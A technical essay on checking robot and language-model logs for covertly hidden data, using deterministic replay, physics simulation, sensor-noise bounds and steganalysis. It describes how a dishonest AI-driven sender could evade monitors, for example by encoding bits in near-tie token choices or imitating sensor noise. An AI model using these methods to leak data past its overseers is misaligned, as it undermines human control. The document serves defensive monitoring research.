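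A gambler in a fair game who starts with 1 has at most a one-in-200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that the estimated honest rates are too low, which brings the total risk to 1%, however often the operator checks the score. That limit assumes that the server keeps getting the same kind of questions as in the trusted sample, which may not be true if an accomplice chooses them.

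A dishonest server that knows the seed can make detection less likely by hiding data only in near-ties. It sends the winner to encode a zero and the runner-up to encode a one, and behaves honestly everywhere else. If it counts wider gaps as near-ties, it can send more data but is more likely to be caught. The researchers tested three limits on the gap for each model, and the table gives the share of 1,000 series in which the alarm went off within 250 answers.

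| Model | Honest tokens that differ | Honest answers with a difference | Cautious sender | Medium sender | Bold sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |

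All the series for one setting reused the same 250 answers in different combinations, so the percentages may not hold for other servers. Even so, a sender can clearly hide more when honest reruns are noisier. The two noisiest models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. A tiny rounding difference might send a token through a different part and so grow into a large difference. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to test it.

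At 0.030 bits per token, the bold sender on Qwen3-30B-A3B would deliver about 2,100 bits in 250 answers without triggering an alarm. This is tiny compared with a model's weights but enough for many passwords. Keeping the seed from the suspect software would help more than a better statistical test. Without the seed, the server could not identify which tokens were close to being chosen, so the test always caught it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest having an isolated system make the random choice, or revealing the random numbers only after the server has committed itself.

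### From words to movements

All these experiments used language models, so applying their results to robots is an inference. Replay should be easier for robots in one respect, because a robot's policy usually serves only that robot and its batch size does not depend on other users. The operator could give the checker an identical computer with identical software, and the checker could replay the decisions one at a time, in the same form as the original. If the policy's operations are like those that Thinking Machines Lab examined, the results should match to the last bit. This is slower than processing many steps in parallel, but the second computer only has to keep up with one robot.

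Two findings are reasons to test replay before relying on it. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues processed one request at a time and still found mismatches, so other users' requests cannot be the only cause. Thinking Machines Lab notes that some graphics-processor operations add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Language models don't use these operations when producing text, but another kind of network might.

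If exact replay fails, the amount of data that could be hidden in a robot's actions depends on how the policy expresses them. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Some of these models divide each movement into, say, 256 steps and output the step number as a token, so the methods for text apply almost directly. Six joints with ten commands a second would produce 60 tokens a second, which could carry 480 bits of hidden data a second if nobody checked them. If 2% of the tokens had two acceptable values, as in the text experiments, only 1.2 bits a second would remain. The true figure may well be higher, because neighbouring steps have almost the same physical effect. A policy may therefore give them similar scores, which would make near-ties more common than in text.

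Other policies output continuous numbers. Many start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over several passes. A seed fixes the starting numbers, but rounding errors could still change the last digits of almost every value, so counting mismatches would be useless. The checker has to count instead how many different values it would accept after rounding to the log's format.

Suppose the example arm also logs the angle its policy commands for each joint, 100 times a second and in steps of 0.001 degree. If honest reruns differ by much less than a step, the checker needs to accept a second value only when the replayed angle is very close to the boundary between two steps. The limits for some assumed differences are as follows.

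| Largest difference between honest reruns | Values the checker must accept | Limit in bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| 0.00001 degree | 2 in 2% of cases, otherwise 1 | 12 |
| 0.0001 degree | 2 in 20% of cases, otherwise 1 | 120 |
| 0.005 degree | 11 | 2,080 |

The number format inside the network also matters. Near 90 degrees, bfloat16 values are half a degree apart, so if the policy produced its angles in that format, a rounding difference could move a command by 500 steps of the log. A checker that knew the format could accept only the two neighbouring bfloat16 values, which would leave room for one bit, rather than the nine bits left by accepting everything between them.

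Karvonen and colleagues' second method, which is closer to a check on continuous actions, compares the numbers inside the network instead of the finished tokens. The server and checker use the same random projection to condense thousands of these numbers into a few, then measure the distance between the two short lists. Every position gives some evidence even when the tokens match, so two tokens were enough to recognise the 4-bit version of a model. A robot's checker could measure the distance between recorded and replayed actions in the same way.

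Such a test would be better at recognising the wrong network than at limiting hidden data. If the checker accepted any set of six commanded angles within a total distance of 0.003 degree of the replay, about 4,200 combinations would pass, so each set could hide 12 bits, or 1,200 bits a second. The operator would also have to measure how much honest actions vary before choosing the distance. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports such measurements for token probabilities, with different batch sizes on three Nvidia processors and one from Huawei.

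Hiding the seed would be harder with a policy that refines random numbers into a movement. A language model computes its scores first, so a sealed unit can add the random numbers afterwards. This kind of policy takes the random numbers as input, so the software running it must have them before it starts. An operator should therefore expect the robot to have the same advantage as a sender that knows the seed.

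To replay a decision, the checker needs the exact camera pixels that reached the robot's computer, so footage from the ceiling can't be used instead. Three colour cameras recording 224 by 224 pixels at ten frames a second would produce about 4.5 megabytes a second, or 390 gigabytes a day, all of which could remain in the hall. The sealed recorder has to store the images before the robot's software crops or shrinks them. Otherwise the software could alter the pixels until the policy produced a particular action, and the replay would confirm that action. Even with genuine images, the robot could point a wrist camera at scenes that bring its policy close to a tie between actions, much as an accomplice can choose questions that produce near-ties in a language model.

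Step-by-step checking works well for robots because each new image shows where the arm actually went, so the replay can restart from there. The exception is a policy with an internal memory. A language model's history is text that the checker has, but a robot's memory may consist of thousands of numbers that no outside equipment records. If the robot reports these numbers, its software can supply values selected to produce particular actions. If the checker recomputes them from the beginning, rounding errors may build up again. A policy that bases each decision only on the last few recorded images and sensor readings avoids both problems.

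## Replaying physical events in simulation

Rerunning the robot's code and neural network reproduces its computer's calculations, but not physical events such as a box sliding across the floor. Ceiling cameras can record where the box went while it is in view, but they cannot measure how hard the gripper pressed on it. A physics simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide, can fill such gaps. The checker enters the objects' shapes, weights and friction and the commands that reached the motors, and the simulator calculates the motion and forces that should have followed.

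How far this narrows the robot's choices depends on how repeatable and how accurate the simulator is, which people often confuse. A simulator is repeatable if it gives the same result every time it starts from the same data, and accurate if its result matches what happens in the real world. For example, a simulator that always puts the box 5 centimetres too far to the left is repeatable but inaccurate.

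### Whether a simulator repeats itself

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) tested the repeatability of CARLA, a driving simulator built on a video game engine. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes through a T-junction in six scenarios, three of which included a collision, and repeated each scenario 1,000 times. They also ran other programs to load the computer's processors by up to 95%. They calculated the standard deviation of each position between runs, took the largest value at any moment, and accepted up to 1 centimetre.

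Pedestrians on their own repeated their paths to within a trillionth of a metre, even when they collided. With cars, the deviation was much larger, reaching 3 centimetres when two passed each other, 31 centimetres when two collided, and 59 centimetres when one hit a pedestrian. In that last scenario, a second car not involved in the collision also began to deviate about five seconds later. All six scenarios stayed within 1 centimetre only when the processor load was at most 75% and the team discarded everything after a collision.

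Rounding errors alone do not explain the deviation, because on one computer they change only when the order of operations changes. Chance and colleagues suspect that a busy operating system interrupts the simulator at different moments in each run, which changes that order. Giving the simulator a higher priority reduced the deviation at 75% load but did not remove it.

Failures can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by about 10 centimetres. An operator who tried only 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of seeing no problem. A checker can rerun the simulation whenever a log fails to match, but if it passes a log that matches any one of ten different results, the robot gains up to $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, for each event.

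Those tests used an old version of CARLA on one computer, and the documentation of current robot simulators is more encouraging. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, is deterministic according to its manual unless the user turns on artificial sensor noise. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, that simulator gives identical results for rigid objects and jointed mechanisms on the same hardware with the same software version. Results can differ on other hardware, and there is no guarantee for cloth or soft objects. An older page, Isaac Lab's *Known Issues*, adds that copies of a scene within one run may diverge because they sit at different distances from the coordinate origin, which affects rounding. A checker should therefore simulate the hall at the same coordinates and on the same type of computer every time.

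Replay is still worth testing on each task separately. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a large collection of robot tests, grades participants by replaying the actions they submit. Its builders therefore check that fresh replays of each task reach the same final state on the grading hardware.

### Whether it matches the world

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven simulators that run on graphics processors, comparing each simulator's runs with each other and with a real experiment. In the experiment, a steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide. The team did this 16 times and recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds. Each simulator ran 16 copies of the scene at once, and the team repeated that ten times. To compare two results, they matched each cube in one with a cube in the other, keeping the pairs as close together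 as possible, and averaged the distances between partners. The table gives these averages in centimetres.

| Simulator | Between repeated runs | Between copies in one run | From the real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 0.00 | 4.76 | 2.52 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.97 |
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.78 |
| Isaac Lab | 0.00 | 4.21 | 5.40 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 1.39 | 0.00 | 3.38 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 2.15 | 4.55 | 4.23 |
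| Madrona | 11.47 | 32.53 | 211.60 |

Four simulators repeated their results exactly, but their errors were larger than the width of a cube. MuJoCo Playground's results varied between runs but were closer to reality than those of three of the four. Madrona's cubes kept sliding because its simulated friction was too weak.

Some of the difference between simulation and reality may come from variation among the 16 real trials rather than from bad physics. If those trials differed from one another, a simulator that always produces the same result could not match all of them. The team also considers its measurements of friction and bounce approximate, and it tested only this one collision scene on a single computer.

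An error of this size could let a robot hide information in its log. Suppose the robot reports where a cube came to rest, in steps of 1 millimetre, and the checker accepts any position within 2.5 centimetres of the simulated one. About 2,000 positions would pass, so the report could carry 11 hidden bits. A camera that located the cube to within 1.5 millimetres would leave nine positions, or about 3 bits. Simulation is therefore a poor substitute for a camera with a clear view, and is mainly useful for what the cameras cannot measure.

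### How small errors grow

Soft objects are harder to replay than rigid ones. In *PhysLDM*, Zhang, Xu and Pan (2026) simulated one soft-body scene five times from byte-identical inputs, and corresponding points on the object ended up as much as 442 millimetres apart. They then ran 300 other scenes twice each, all about a metre across and about one second long. The two runs differed at the end by more than roughly 1 centimetre in 23.7% of these scenes, and by more than 5 centimetres in 7.7%. In one case, a soft key dropped on the ground fell over in a different direction each time.

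The graphics processor introduces tiny differences, and the motion then amplifies them. Engineers can remove the processor's differences by using a deterministic program, as one group of cloth tasks in *Embodied First Exam* already does. That makes the simulation repeatable, but a real key's motion also amplifies small differences. Nobody can measure the key's starting position exactly, so even a simulator with perfect physics may predict the wrong direction.

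An open-loop replay starts from one recorded state and receives no corrections afterwards. If an error doubles every half second, an initial error $e_0$ grows after $t$ seconds to

$$e(t) = e_0 \times 2^{t/0.5}.$$

An error of one millimetre grows to one metre after about ten doublings, which take five seconds. Reducing the initial error to a thousandth of a millimetre would require extremely good equipment and would delay this by only another five seconds.

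Whether errors grow depends on the kind of motion. When the hypothetical arm moves freely, its controller keeps pulling each joint towards the commanded angle, so a small error in the replayed angle shrinks. Errors typically grow during collisions, when an object is balanced on an edge, and when a robot has to keep itself upright.

To hold an unstable replay on track, the checker needs a steady supply of information about what really happened. Suppose it knows an object's position to within a range of 2 millimetres. Half a second later, the range of possible positions has doubled to 4 millimetres. One yes-or-no answer, stating which half of the range the object is in, brings it back to 2. That is one bit every half second, or 2 bits a second, for each unstable direction, meaning each independent way in which errors can grow. If the errors in direction $i$ double every $T_i$ seconds, the total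 is

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i} \text{ bits per second},$$

so a replay with three such directions needs at least 6 bits a second. Sensor noise and imperfect physics raise the requirement.

These bits add nothing to the residual if they come from the independent record, but each answer could be a hidden bit if they come from the robot log.

### Resetting the replay to the record

Re-anchored replay supplies this information each time it resets the simulation to the recorded state. The language-model checks did this at every token. Suppose the record is accurate to 1 millimetre and errors double every half second. Resetting every tenth of a second then keeps the error below 1.2 millimetres, while resetting every two seconds lets it reach 16 millimetres. These figures assume that the simulator models the physics perfectly, so a real checker would need a wider tolerance.

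ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation* lists two ways to make a robot demonstration repeatable on another machine: storing its states and fixing the seeds of its random choices. Only stored states help with a real event, because the real world has no seed.

A full state includes speeds as well as positions. An object whose speed is wrong by 10 millimetres a second will be 5 millimetres out of place after half a second, even without any doubling. Cameras measure only positions, so the checker has to calculate speeds from successive frames and allow for the error this introduces.

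The recorded states also have to come from outside the robot. If the checker reset the invented arm's replay twice a second to six joint angles from the robot log, those angles would go unchecked. At 20 bits each, they could carry 240 hidden bits a second, and the replay would still match them.

### Randomness caused by missing data

The width of the tolerance band between resets depends on how irregular the events are, and sliding is often considered very irregular. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) examined experiments in which a robot arm pushed a rectangular object 2,000 times on each of four surfaces: plywood and the plastics ABS, Delrin and polyurethane. Every push started at the same point on the object, went in the same direction relative to it, and covered 150 millimetres at 20 millimetres a second. The resulting paths still spread widely,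 and on some surfaces they formed separate clusters.

One response is to treat friction as random. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (Zhou, Bagnell and Mason, 2017) describes the friction between an object and its support as inherently stochastic. Its simulator draws friction values from a probability distribution, so it predicts a range of outcomes for each push.

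Ma and Rodriguez found a simpler explanation for much of the spread. After each push, the robot dragged the object back by an off-centre ring, which changed the object's orientation by a small or large amount. The surfaces also resisted sliding more in some directions than in others, as expected of wood, whose fibres run parallel. Pushes that were identical relative to the object therefore met different friction depending on which way the object faced in the room. When they plotted the paths in room coordinates instead of relative to the object, paths from different starting orientations seldom crossed.

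They then fitted a curve that predicts the outcome from the starting orientation alone. The table compares the original spread with the curve's prediction error.

| Surface | Rotation: original spread | Rotation: remaining error | Sideways shift: original spread | Sideways shift: remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurethane | 4.53° | 1.14° | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Plywood | 4.74° | 2.07° | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm |
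| ABS | 3.21° | 2.99° | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Delrin | 1.28° | 1.28° | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm |

A simulation supported the explanation. With direction-dependent friction, it reproduced how the outcome on plywood varied with the starting orientation. With ordinary friction, all 500 simulated pushes followed the same path.

The curve was fitted to the same pushes it was tested on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. It also barely improved the predictions of rotation on ABS and didn't improve them on Delrin. On both surfaces, the cycle of pushing and dragging kept returning the object to a few starting directions, so its orientation varied too little to explain much. Hundreds of pushes over the same area also wore the surface down, and Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining spread to such wear and to unevenness.

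Data on weight can also be missing. Bauza, Alet and colleagues (2019), in *Omnipush*, built 250 objects from interchangeable parts, some with added weights of 60 or 150 grams, and pushed each object 250 times. Objects with the same outline moved differently depending on where the weight was, which is hard to see on video. A checker that relied on the cameras might attribute the difference to chance, when weighing the parts would explain it. Bauza and colleagues still describe pushing as "experimentally stochastic", and they pushed five objects 2,500 times each to estimate the noise that no model could remove. It is still unclear how much of that noise better measurements would eliminate.

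A missing measurement can let many more values in a robot log pass a check. Suppose the robot reports how far an object on polyurethane turned, in steps of 0.1 degree, and the checker accepts values within three standard deviations either way. About 270 values would pass without the starting orientation, but only 69 would pass with it, a reduction of 2 bits per push. An operator whose replay results scatter should therefore look for another quantity the cameras could record before widening the tolerance.

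### Recording only what a model fails to predict

A drone flying outdoors meets gusts of wind that nobody can reproduce, and most drones carry no instrument to measure them. In *RVPLAYER*, Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022) describe a recorder for drones and ground vehicles that calculates the wind's effect from the vehicle's motion. They designed it to help investigators find the cause of a crash.

A mathematical model runs alongside the real vehicle as a shadow. The team starts from the standard equations for that type of vehicle and adjusts their constants to data from normal trips. Let $s$ be the vehicle's state (its position, speed, angles and rates of turning), $\dot{s}$ the rate at which that state changes, and $u$ the commands to the motors. The real motion follows

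$$\dot{s} = F(s) + G(s)u + d,$$

where $F$ describes how the vehicle would move by itself, $G$ describes the effect of the motors, and $d$ is the disturbance, which covers everything else. The recorder estimates the disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured motion:

$$\hat{d} = \dot{s}_{\text{measured}} - \left[F(s) + G(s)u\right].$$

If the motors should accelerate a drone by 2.0 metres per second squared and it accelerates by only 1.4, the disturbance is −0.6. The recorder can store this value without identifying whether the cause was wind, rain or an error in the model.

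The recorder saves setting changes and other single events in full, but saves positions, angles and sensor readings only twice a second. It sets the rate for disturbances by dividing the model's current prediction error by the largest error in normal trial runs, then multiplying the result by the frequency of the vehicle's control loop. If the loop runs 400 times a second, the recorder saves 100 disturbance entries a second when the error is a quarter of the normal maximum, and all 400 when the error exceeds that maximum.

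This reduced the logging to 6.57% of what a simple recorder would need. In one example with a drone, 4.04 gigabytes a day became 0.17. An investigator can then replay the trip in a simulator, which repeats four steps:

1. Carry out any recorded event that is due, such as a change of a setting.
2. Add the latest recorded disturbance to the acceleration.
3. Calculate the vehicle's next state.
4. At regular intervals, reset the position to the recorded one.

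Across all vehicles and routes, the average error was below 0.73 metres in position and 6.4 degrees in angle. Leaving out the disturbances made the position errors about 4.6 times as large and the angle errors 3.9 times as large. In 18 test flights with three real drones in an urban area, the position error during replay never exceeded 0.49 metres.

Because the disturbances are separate from the effects of the motors, investigators can also change one thing and keep the same wind. In one case, an attacker altered a setting that governs a drone's speed control. The drone flew normally for days and crashed only when it made a sharp turn in a strong gust. In the replay, the drone did not crash when investigators either undid that change or removed the gust. It still crashed when they undid an unrelated settings change. Choi and colleagues tested the method on 1,194 attack instances involving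 real vehicles, simulated vehicles and recorded car journeys, and report that it identified every cause with no false positives.

The 6.57% figure is not a valid estimate of the residual, so it does not imply that the invented arm could hide about 790 of its 12,000 bits a second. The replay reproduces the trip only approximately, but a checker must account for every digit that leaves the hall. The recorder also takes all its data from the vehicle's own sensors, so its predictions do not start from an independent record.

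### Who measures the disturbance

Choi and colleagues assume that an attacker can deceive the sensors or send false settings, but cannot directly alter the recorder or its data. They write that if someone hijacks the control software, "the log cannot be trusted". The same problem arises when a robot's own control software tries to leak data.

The method uses one measurement from outside the vehicle, the location of the wreck. When a replay fails to reproduce a crash, investigators suspect false sensor readings and compare the final satellite position with the real crash site. If the two agree, they replay the trip with the motion sensors alone and compare the result with the satellite positions, and so on through the other sensors. One trustworthy measurement can therefore be used to check several sensors in turn. This fails if an attacker has falsified several sensors at once, because there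 is then nothing reliable to compare the remaining sensors with. Ceiling cameras would supply a trustworthy position throughout the trip instead of only at its end.

When the robot is the only source of data on disturbances, a made-up gust of wind can explain any disagreement between the replay and the log. Suppose a drone logs six disturbance values, three for pushes and three for rotation, as 16-bit numbers 400 times a second. If nothing checks these values, they could carry 38,400 bits a second, more than three times the hypothetical arm's whole log.

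Cameras can rule out a large false disturbance in the log, because a strong false gust would carry the replayed drone away from the path they filmed. But a false push of 1 metre per second squared that lasts 2.5 milliseconds, followed by an equal push back, moves the replayed drone by only about 0.006 millimetres, which is too little for an ordinary camera to detect. The checker therefore has to count rapid changes in the reported disturbance as part of the residual.

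The checker can avoid relying on the robot's figures by calculating the disturbance itself from the filmed motion and the motor commands that it has already replayed. Its precision depends on how quickly the disturbance changes. To find an acceleration, the checker compares three successive positions. If each has an error of $\sigma$ and they are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, the error in the acceleration is

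$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{6}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The hypothetical arm's cameras are accurate to 0.005 degree. Calculating acceleration from readings a hundredth of a second apart gives an error of about 120 degrees per second squared, which is too large to be useful. Readings a tenth of a second apart reduce the error to 1.2, but they blur any disturbance shorter than that interval.

Instruments that measure forces directly can cover the faster changes. A force-sensing plate under the arm's base would register a knock within milliseconds, and a wind gauge would do something similar for a drone. Each would need its own connection to the input recorder. If technicians outside the hall want to see the disturbances, the checker can send them its own estimate and remove the robot's, so that the robot can't influence the numbers.

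## Room for data inside legitimate sensor disagreement

Two untampered sensors that work properly and measure the same joint almost never give exactly the same number, so even a checker with good cameras and an accurate simulator has to accept small differences. How much difference it has to accept depends on why the sensors disagree. The checker can correct an error that repeats, such as a camera that always reads slightly high, but its tolerance has to cover random errors.

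### Why two honest sensors disagree

Noise is the random part of a measurement. Bas (2016), in *Natural Steganography*, lists three sources in a digital camera. The number of photons that reach a pixel varies by chance between exposures. The circuits that read and amplify the signal add fluctuations, and rounding the result to a whole number adds a small error. Lamshöft separates sensor noise from real fluctuations in the thing measured, such as movement in a liquid. The checker can confirm ripples in a water tank because a second sensor close by will register them too, but it cannot confirm noise that arises inside one instrument.

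Calibration errors are usually larger than noise but easier to remove. The AksIM-2, for example, is a magnetic encoder, which measures a joint's angle by reading a magnetised ring on its shaft. If the ring is slightly off-centre, the reading is too high on one side of the turn and too low on the other. The data sheet, *AksIM-2 Off-Axis Rotary Absolute Magnetic Encoder* (2024), states that careful mounting typically reduces the error to ±0.05 degree with one of the larger rings. Built-in self-calibration then reduces the error to between ±0.004 and ±0.014 degree, depending on the ring. The manufacturer, RLS, gives the upper end of that range as ±0.020 degree on its product page, *AksIM-2 Off-Axis Rotary Absolute Magnetic Encoder Module*.

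An error that repeats on each turn gives the robot no room to hide data once the checker has measured it. If the operator of the invented arm instead widened the tolerance band to ±0.05 degree to cover the error, 101 values would pass instead of 31, and the limit on hidden data would rise from 2,970 to about 4,000 bits a second.

Delay causes disagreement when the arm is moving. The AksIM-2 has a delay of 10 microseconds on its faster connections and 55 to 110 microseconds on its slower ones. A joint turning at 90 degrees a second moves 0.0009 degree in the first case and 0.005 to 0.010 degree in the second. Clock errors can be much larger than these delays. A Clearpath Robotics data sheet for a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, allows a clock error of up to 1 millisecond. At the same joint speed, that would shift an angle by 0.09 degree, six times the half-width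 of the arm's band.

Two sensors may also measure slightly different things. An encoder measures the rotation of a shaft, while a ceiling camera records the outside of the arm. If a heavy load bends a one-metre arm by a tenth of a millimetre, the angle measured by the camera will differ from the encoder's by about 0.006 degree, even though both measurements are correct.

Rounding is usually the smallest source of disagreement. Rounding logged values to steps of size $\Delta$ adds an error with a standard deviation of $\Delta/\sqrt{12}$, which is about 0.0003 degree for the arm's 0.001-degree steps.

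Lidars are far less precise than encoders. Livox lists a random distance error for its Mid-360S of up to 2 centimetres at 10 metres and up to 4 centimetres at 0.2 metres. The beam's direction can be off by nearly 0.15 degree, or 2.6 centimetres sideways at 10 metres. Mitka and Klapa (2025), in *Procedure and Accuracy Assessment Results of Livox MID-360 Scanners*, compared 35 units of the closely related Mid-360 with a surveying scanner in a 37-metre laboratory. All 35 met the manufacturer's figures. Some of the error followed a pattern, which a checker could learn and subtract. The height error changed by a small step at a distance of 10 to 12 metres, and the horizontal errors depended slightly on direction. The random error was large enough that the software could not recognise reference spheres 10 centimetres across at any distance.

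### The robot's own noise as a floor

An obvious way to narrow the band is to buy better external sensors, but this helps only up to a point. Suppose the arm's own angle readings have a standard deviation of 0.003 degree and the camera record has one of 0.004. Independent errors combine by their squares:

$$\sqrt{0.003^2 + 0.004^2} = 0.005 \text{ degree},$$

which is the figure used for the arm so far. Averaging $n$ independent external sensors divides the record's error by $\sqrt{n}$, so four sensors halve it and sixteen reduce it to a quarter.

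| External sensors | Error of the record | Difference between log and record | Honest bits per reading | Honest bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004° | 0.0050° | 4.37 | 2,620 |
| 4 | 0.002° | 0.0036° | 3.90 | 2,340 |
| 16 | 0.001° | 0.0032° | 3.71 | 2,220 |
| Perfect record | 0 | 0.0030° | 3.63 | 2,180 |

Adding fifteen sensors reduces the honest residual by only 15%. Even a perfect record leaves 3.63 bits per reading, because no outside instrument can reproduce the noise inside the robot's own sensor. The set of accepted values, which limits how much data a dishonest robot can hide, shrinks from 31 to about 19, so the limit falls from 2,970 to about 2,550 bits per second.

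The sixteen cameras' errors also have to be independent. If half of each camera's 0.004-degree error comes from a shared cause, such as one inaccurate survey of the hall, averaging cannot remove that 0.002 degrees. The honest residual with sixteen cameras is then 3.94 bits, slightly worse than with four fully independent ones.

The only way to detect changes smaller than the legitimate disagreement between sensors is to record the robot's own sensor signal before the AI can change it, as the sealed recorder does when it taps the cable from a joint sensor. The sensor itself may still accept commands from the robot. On some connections to the AksIM-2 encoder, for example, the robot's computer can send commands that change the encoder's zero position or start a new calibration. An operator who relies on the tap has to block those commands, or the AI could influence the signal before it reaches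 the recorder.

The number of bits the noise can hold depends on how large the noise is compared with the log's steps, so a more precise sensor does not necessarily leave less room for data. The AS5047P, a less precise angle sensor from ams, has a noise of 0.068 degree, over 20 times that of the arm's sensors. But it has only 16,384 steps per turn, so its noise covers about as many steps as theirs. The following table shows how much of each sensor's data would remain unpredictable if the record were perfect.

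| Sensor | Own noise | Step in the log | Bits per value | Values per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented arm, six joints | 0.003° | 0.001° | 3.6 | 600 | 2,180 |
| Six AS5047P sensors | 0.068° | 0.022° | 3.7 | 600 | 2,200 |
| Mid-360S lidar | 2 cm | 1 mm | 6.4 | 200,000 | 1.3 million |
| One-megapixel camera | about 1 grey level | 1 grey level | 2 | 30 million | 60 million |

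The lidar row assumes distances in whole millimetres and noise at the top of the manufacturer's range. The camera row uses Bas's measurements of a black-and-white Leica, which imply noise of 1.1 grey levels out of 256 at a fifth of full brightness and 1.7 at half brightness, or roughly 2.2 and 2.8 bits per pixel. If we round down to two bits, a one-megapixel camera at 30 frames a second has room for 60 million bits a second, 5,000 times the arm's entire log.

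This figure assumes a checker with a perfect model of the scene. A real checker would have to predict the robot's images from cameras with different positions, lenses and reflections, which would leave even more room for hidden data. Compressing the video before sending it sets a separate limit, since a stream of 5 million bits a second cannot carry more than 5 million hidden bits a second.

### What statistical tests can catch

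The checker can also subtract the record from the log and study the differences over a longer period, much as someone replaying a language model can combine weak evidence from many answers.

One way to look for hidden data is to measure the spread of the readings. Suppose the software moves every reading up or down by one step according to a hidden message. The honest spread is 5 steps, so the message increases it by 2%, to $\sqrt{5^2 + 1^2} = 5.10$ steps. An estimate of the spread from $n$ independent readings has a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{2n}$. After about 11,500 readings, which the arm produces in 19 seconds, the increase is three times this error.

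Correlation over time can expose a sender even faster. If the genuine errors drift slowly, with a correlation of 0.95 between successive readings, and the software replaces them with independent random values, the correlation drops to zero. A hundred readings from one joint are enough to measure the correlation to within about 0.1, so the checker would notice the drop after a second.

Tests can also look for the characteristics of a particular device, since tiny manufacturing differences give each sensor its own noise pattern. *NoiSense* (2017) examined 44 sensors of six types in water treatment and distribution systems, and identified individual sensors by their noise with up to 97% accuracy. The method aims to detect replaced or manipulated sensors, and it would also expose crude artificial noise. Even at 97% accuracy, a check run every minute would name the wrong sensor about twice an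 hour, so a single failure should not trigger an alarm.

None of these tests can catch a sender whose data exactly matches the statistics of honest noise. According to *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), the amount of data such a sender can hide grows in proportion to the amount sent. Testing the arm's log for correlation is still useful, because a sender who has to imitate the slow drift can hide only about 1,600 bits a second instead of 2,620.

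Exact imitation is hard because the software starts with readings that already contain real noise, and anything it adds increases the spread. It can hide more data if the operator overestimates the sensor's noise. Suppose the noise is really 0.002 degree, but the operator believes it is 0.003. Added noise of $\sqrt{0.003^2 - 0.002^2} = 0.0022$ degree would then make the log look normal and could hold 3.2 bits a reading, or about 1,900 bits a second. The operator should therefore measure each sensor on a test bench before the AI has access to it, and again after repairs. In the AksIM-2, noise increases exponentially with the gap between the ring and the part that reads it, so remounting a sensor may change its noise considerably.

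### Measured capacities and detection rates

Bas tested this kind of imitation with photographs. A camera's ISO setting controls how strongly it amplifies the signal, and a higher setting gives a noisier picture. The method hides data in a picture taken at ISO 1000 by adding changes that resemble the extra noise of ISO 1250. Bas photographed 172 scenes at both settings and cut the pictures into 10,320 smaller ones per setting.

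The pictures carried an average of 1.24 hidden bits per pixel. A detector trained on examples with and without hidden data was wrong in 41% to 43% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When an established method, S-UNIWARD, hid the same amount of data, the detector was wrong in only 12% of cases. Bas suggests that simplifications in the noise model, particularly ignoring rounding, made the imitation slightly imperfect. *Natural Steganography in JPEG Domain with a Linear Development Pipeline* (2020) extends the approach to compressed colour pictures, and notes that only the gap between the two ISO settings limits its capacity.

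At 1.24 bits per pixel, the one-megapixel video would carry 37 million hidden bits a second. But if a detector is right 58% of the time on single frames and its errors on different frames are independent, a majority vote over about 200 frames would be right 99% of the time. The camera takes 200 frames in seven seconds. The detector probably makes similar errors on frames of the same scene, which would slow detection. Even so, the result for single photographs is a poor guide to how long hidden data in a continuous video could go undetected.

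Lamshöft's sender in the water treatment plant was harder to detect when it used fewer readings, but it also sent less data. Using only every third suitable reading cut the water-flow sensor's rate from 2.84 to 0.94 hidden bits a second, and the water-level sensor's from 4.28 to 1.42. Only 35% of the flow readings and 53% of the level readings had enough noise to hold data. For example, the flow sensor reports a constant 0.00 when no water flows, so any change would be obvious.

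### The square-root law

A sender who imitates honest noise imperfectly can escape detection for a while, but has to hide less in each reading as the log grows. This is the square-root law of steganography, under which the amount of data that can be hidden safely grows only with the square root of the amount of data sent. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a sender who can hide $y$ bits in one file at a certain risk of detection, but only $2y$ bits in a file four times as long at the same risk.

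Ker's proof for a simple case shows why. The data is a string of $n$ zeros and ones. An honest digit is a one with probability $p$, and a digit that holds hidden data is a one with a slightly different probability $q$. If $m$ digits hold data, the number of ones changes by about

$$m(q-p), \quad\text{while chance alone makes it vary by about}\quad \sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.6$ and a million digits, hiding data in 1,000 of them adds about 100 extra ones, which is small compared with the chance variation of 500. With 100 million digits, the chance variation is 5,000, so data in 10,000 digits would be equally hard to notice. The string is 100 times as long but can hide only ten times as much data. As $n$ grows, the detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, while every possible detector becomes almost useless if $m$ grows more slowly.

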